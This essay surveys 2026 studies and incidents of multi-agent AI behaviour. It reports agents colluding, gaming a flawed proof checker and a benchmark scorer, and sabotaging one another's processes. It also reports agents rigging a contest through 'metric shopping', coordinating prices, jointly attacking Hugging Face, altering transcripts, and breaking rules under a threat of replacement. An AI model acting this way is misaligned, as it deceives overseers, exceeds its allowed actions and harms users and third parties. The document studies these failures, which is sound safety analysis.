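In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents an explicit option to collude in each of three rounds. If the number of colluders reached a threshold, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that did not collude kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the result.

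Colluding increases an agent's expected capital only if the group has a better than even chance of reaching the threshold. If each of the other seven agents colludes independently with the same probability, that probability has to exceed a tipping point:

| Colluders needed | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 9% |
| 4 of 8 | 36% |
| 6 of 8 | 64% |
| 8 of 8 | 91% |

Before the game, Han and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B not to collude. When collusion needed four colluders to succeed, this training lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% using a method that learns from pairs of good and bad answers, and to 35.7% using GRPO. Even the lower rate is almost exactly at the tipping point. Over the following rounds, collusion increased when it needed two or four colluders and decreased when it needed six or eight. This matches the calculation, since early successes encourage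 colluders in the next round and early failures discourage them.

The rebound shows that experience in memory can outweigh earlier training. PROVE's effect lasted longer, possibly because its training included the runs in which contradictory feedback builds up, whereas Han and colleagues trained on 350 separate decisions. The games also differ too much for a direct comparison. In the coordination game, colluding is often the best response given the payoffs and does not harm the other agents, so calling it "collusion" overstates the harm.

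A similar decline occurred in agents that worked alone. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool for mathematics, then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. After five rounds of these, the version trained with GRPO used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

### When designers provide neither an offer nor a reward

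*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether agents start colluding on their own. Its agents share a cooperative task, such as dividing software jobs among a team, and two of them can also talk privately. In the main condition, nobody suggests that these two should favour themselves.

To detect whether they do, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's *regret*, the difference between the best reward it could have earned, given everyone else's choices, and the reward it actually earned. The *coalition advantage* is then

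coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

Suppose Alice and Bob have regrets of 1 and 2, which average 1.5, and the other four agents average 4. The coalition advantage is the difference, 2.5, so the pair came closer to its best available choices than the others did. A positive value can arise by chance, so the researchers compare it with the value from the same tasks without private talk.

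The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, hardly more than the nine or ten expected by chance. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the gain was not reliable. With instructions to maximise the pair's joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models.

The conversations changed more clearly than the actions. A language model rated the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and its scores were 0.51 points higher when two agents could talk privately without instructions to favour themselves. Some of that increase may reflect ordinary coordination, since talking privately also gave the agents more opportunity to plan. In a follow-up with 50 repetitions, GPT-4.1-mini did gain a measurable advantage, averaging 2.18. But the researchers had chosen that model because it had already shown a large effect, so the result is a reason to test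 more models with as many repetitions rather than evidence about models in general.

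## Large groups of agents: two laboratory studies and the incidents of 2026

In a large group, a trick that one agent discovers can spread to many others before any person notices. In the Google DeepMind study that Import AI described, 100 agents were working on maths problems, and a trick spread this way in less than half an hour.

### A flawed proof checker

Every agent was a copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own mathematical persona. The group had 71 conjectures to prove in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* report that the agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the checker accepted a proof, the system added it to the library.

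The prompt included an instruction to collaborate and a warning that any attempt to bypass the checker would earn zero credit. Only the checker enforced this warning, and it did not fully verify that a submission proved the intended statement. The system locked each problem once it had an accepted proof, so the agents were racing for credit as well as collaborating.

In the first 57 minutes, the group genuinely solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a way to turn a hard problem into a trivial one without the checker detecting it. Other agents found its fraudulent proofs in the library, worked out the method and shared it in private messages. About 27 minutes later, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, at about twice the earlier pace. Neither account mentions training during the run, so the agents presumably changed their behaviour because of what they read.

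Kumari and The Next Web give the same breakdown of the group:

| Response to the exploit | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used it and dismissed the rule | 9% |
| Refused at first, then used it | 5% |
| Reported it or objected | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that noticed, 24 objected and 14 cheated. All of them were copies of one model, so the difference must come from their personas, what each had read, or chance. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but it gives only one set of percentages, and the split may vary from run to run.

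The lock put pressure on honest agents, because without it a fraudulent proof would not have hurt them. Suppose that an honest proof of a remaining problem takes an hour on average and that cheating agents reach any given problem after 15 minutes on average. If both times follow the exponential distribution, the usual model for events that can happen at any moment, the honest agent finishes first with probability 15 ÷ (15 + 60) = 20%.

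The lack of punishment also mattered. One agent that changed sides reasoned that the threat in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff". The agents in Shi and colleagues' checking game had similarly relaxed a written rule after feedback repeatedly contradicted it.

### How the cheating and the warnings spread

The agent prover-beta lost a difficult problem, looked up the winning proof in the library and found the trick. It warned three other agents by private message, filed bug reports and stopped working. Another agent, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test, posted a warning on the public board and left the simulation. Some other agents demanded that the organisers reopen the problems, and others staged a boycott. In an environment that trained its agents, withholding help in this way could also change what the others learn, which is the mechanism behind social sanction gaming.

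The cheating and the policing both depended on agents seeing one another's work, so they used the same channels. Any agent that could copy a fraudulent proof could also inspect it. The DeepMind researchers therefore argue against cutting off communication and recommend channels that people can monitor and audit.

The Next Web claims that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. This is true of Prover-theta, which found the trick alone and could have kept claiming problems without the others. But 13 other agents also cheated, and many of them learned how from the library or from messages, so isolation would probably have slowed the collapse.

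The objectors failed because they could not remove a proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over. Even someone watching the feedback channel would have had less than half an hour to act. An automatic pause after several complaints would be faster, though agents competing for credit could then file false complaints to block their rivals.

At least one agent suspected that the organisers had planted the problems to test whether agents would cheat. If many of the objectors shared this suspicion, the 24% may overstate the share that would object during ordinary work.

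### Three agents with incompatible instructions

DeepMind's agents had a common task and competed for credit. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the agents had no score to compete for, but they could not all carry out their instructions. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the Python back end of the same service in a different language. They shared one machine for four hours, and none knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

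Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's processes, locked one another's accounts and disguised their own programs as someone else's. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the other agents' access. It noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable.

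The situation resembles the game of Chicken. An agent wins if the others give way, but if none do, the service breaks and no agent fulfils its instructions. Unlike the drivers in Chicken, the agents could also stop and ask a person which language to use.

Anthropic distinguishes four outcomes: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all agreed on a way to resolve the conflict; and unsettled, where none of these happened. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

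In many truces, the agents apologised in messages attached to their code, removed the sabotage and asked a human to decide. The final outcome doesn't show all of the conflict. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster.

A truce is also not always what the users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions, so the agents made a decision that belonged to the users.

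Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do. It doesn't link the improvement to any particular kind of training, and the newer models differ from the older ones in many ways. The experiment shows that incompatible instructions are enough to start a conflict between copies of one model, even without any reward during the run.

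### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model often act alike without agreeing to, because they share weights. In one of Anthropic's other experiments, 30 agents started a software project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their first branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

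Agents that all behave the same way can overload a shared resource. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, many of them began sending requests repeatedly, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Agents can also coordinate to raise prices. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the cent without one, by reading the public listings.

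Groups of copies also tend to ignore information that only one member has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. All four agents knew the facts favouring the worse option, but the facts favouring the better one were split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An agent that discovers cheating faces a similar problem, because it has to persuade others who have seen only that the cheating works.

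Copies can still become different once they have different histories. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools, specialised in different kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computation, but they searched a narrower part of the code. Within that part, the two methods were about equally efficient. The separate agents found only 12 of the group's 266 flaws.

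### The Hugging Face incident

Unlike Anthropic and DeepMind, which gave their agents ways to communicate, OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart when it tested them in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from message logs and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

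ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one of them started a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents divided the work. One agent, whose own task was impossible, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the agent with the impossible task. The agents also developed signals for claiming or vetoing a piece of work, though they sometimes coordinated poorly or came into conflict.

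The agents wanted a passing score. Within hours, they could produce correct flags without solving their tasks. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate answer.

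The agents were wrong about the second check. They organised a large project around a scoring rule they had inferred from a document, so someone who knew only the actual rule would have predicted their behaviour poorly. If the agents had known that a correct flag was enough, they would not have had their main reason for attacking Hugging Face.

Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined. They recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* quotes reasoning from OpenAI's presentation in which an agent justifies continuing with the words "peers doing it".

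The board mainly attracted agents that were already looking for a way around their tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the number was 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. The 90% figure applies to such agents after they had found one another. This may help explain why it looks far worse than the DeepMind result, where most of the agents that noticed the cheating objected.

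The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the material. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. Agents had also altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to the investigators to be small tests. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives because they depend less on interpretation.

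In September, a Reuters investigation found that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to share answers to a timed test (summarised in Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026).

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some experiments on the board could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. An agent might disable its target program, for example, to see whether the system would load an easier version. If it didn't, the agent would almost certainly fail its task, but the others would learn something. The coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find agents with little of their computing budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One recruiter argued that the volunteer had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others.

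Agents sometimes took a while to persuade. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that reasoned "We should obey collective", then stalled, and finally seems to have agreed to an experiment that would end in its own failure.

Agents usually gave up little by making these sacrifices. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and the experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and adds 3 for the group. If it valued another agent's pass at only 1% of its own, those 3 would be worth 0.03 to it, more than the 0.02 it gives up, so it would volunteer. A slight inclination to help is therefore enough to produce this behaviour, even in an agent that doesn't generally put the group first.

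Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offers three hypotheses in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Training for helpfulness may have made the agents easy to pressure. They may have picked up ideas of solidarity from human writing. Or multi-agent training with a shared objective may have taught them that a sacrifice can benefit the group. The recruiters succeeded after repeated requests, which fits the first hypothesis particularly well but doesn't rule out the other two.

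### Did multi-agent training cause this?

A score clearly shaped what the agents did in two of the three cases. DeepMind's agents competed for credit, and OpenAI's were trying to pass a test. The effect of earlier training is much less clear, because nobody compared the same model with and without multi-agent training.

The most direct evidence for such training is a researcher's remark, reported by Wijk and colleagues, that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why they treated messages from strangers as instructions. The investigators did not pursue the point because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the causes of the behaviour in training. OpenAI also removed some details about the training of the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

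Ordinary training on outcomes could have produced much of the same behaviour. A model that earns a reward whenever it passes its own task can learn to try every available method, including asking other agents for help. OpenAI has said agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If those boards helped the agents pass, the reward would have reinforced using them, even though nobody intended to train the agents together.

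Suppose 16 agents train on the same impossible task. Four find a board, and three of those pass by using a trick they read there. The other 12 fail. The average score is 3 ÷ 16 = 0.19. Before scaling, the four runs with the board have an average advantage of 0.75 − 0.19 = +0.56, and the other 12 have an advantage of −0.19. The update makes agents more likely to look for a board, although each earns only its own score.

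Training on individual scores might not discourage an agent from giving up its own task to help others. If all 16 runs of a hopeless task score zero, every run's advantage is zero, so the agent that gave up is not penalised. It would be penalised only if it had a real chance of passing.

Shared weights could also explain why so many agents joined the attack so quickly. When one model supplies about 95% of the agents, an argument that persuades one will often persuade the rest. Shared weights alone don't explain the assignments and recruiters, since those agents were doing different jobs. Copies may also favour one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that two of five models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more consideration for members of their own model family than for other models. Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether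 consideration for other agents drove the cooperation in the Hugging Face incident.

The prompts and the situation mattered as well. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an experiment by AE Studio, an AI company, in which coding agents had to repair a program while guarding a secret key. A forum of 24 other agents offered the solution in return for the key and required newcomers to run an untrusted script. The agents gave up the key in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. In a separate comparison, 34% ran the script when their prompt included a threat to replace them if they failed, compared with 19% without the threat.

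AE Studio changed only the agents' circumstances, so group pressure and a threat can cause rule-breaking without any further training. But GPT-6.1-Sol refused the group's requests in all 50 of its trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was among the models that gave up the key most often. How developers built or trained these models must therefore affect how they respond to such pressure, but we can't tell from this experiment whether training alongside other agents makes them more or less likely to give in.
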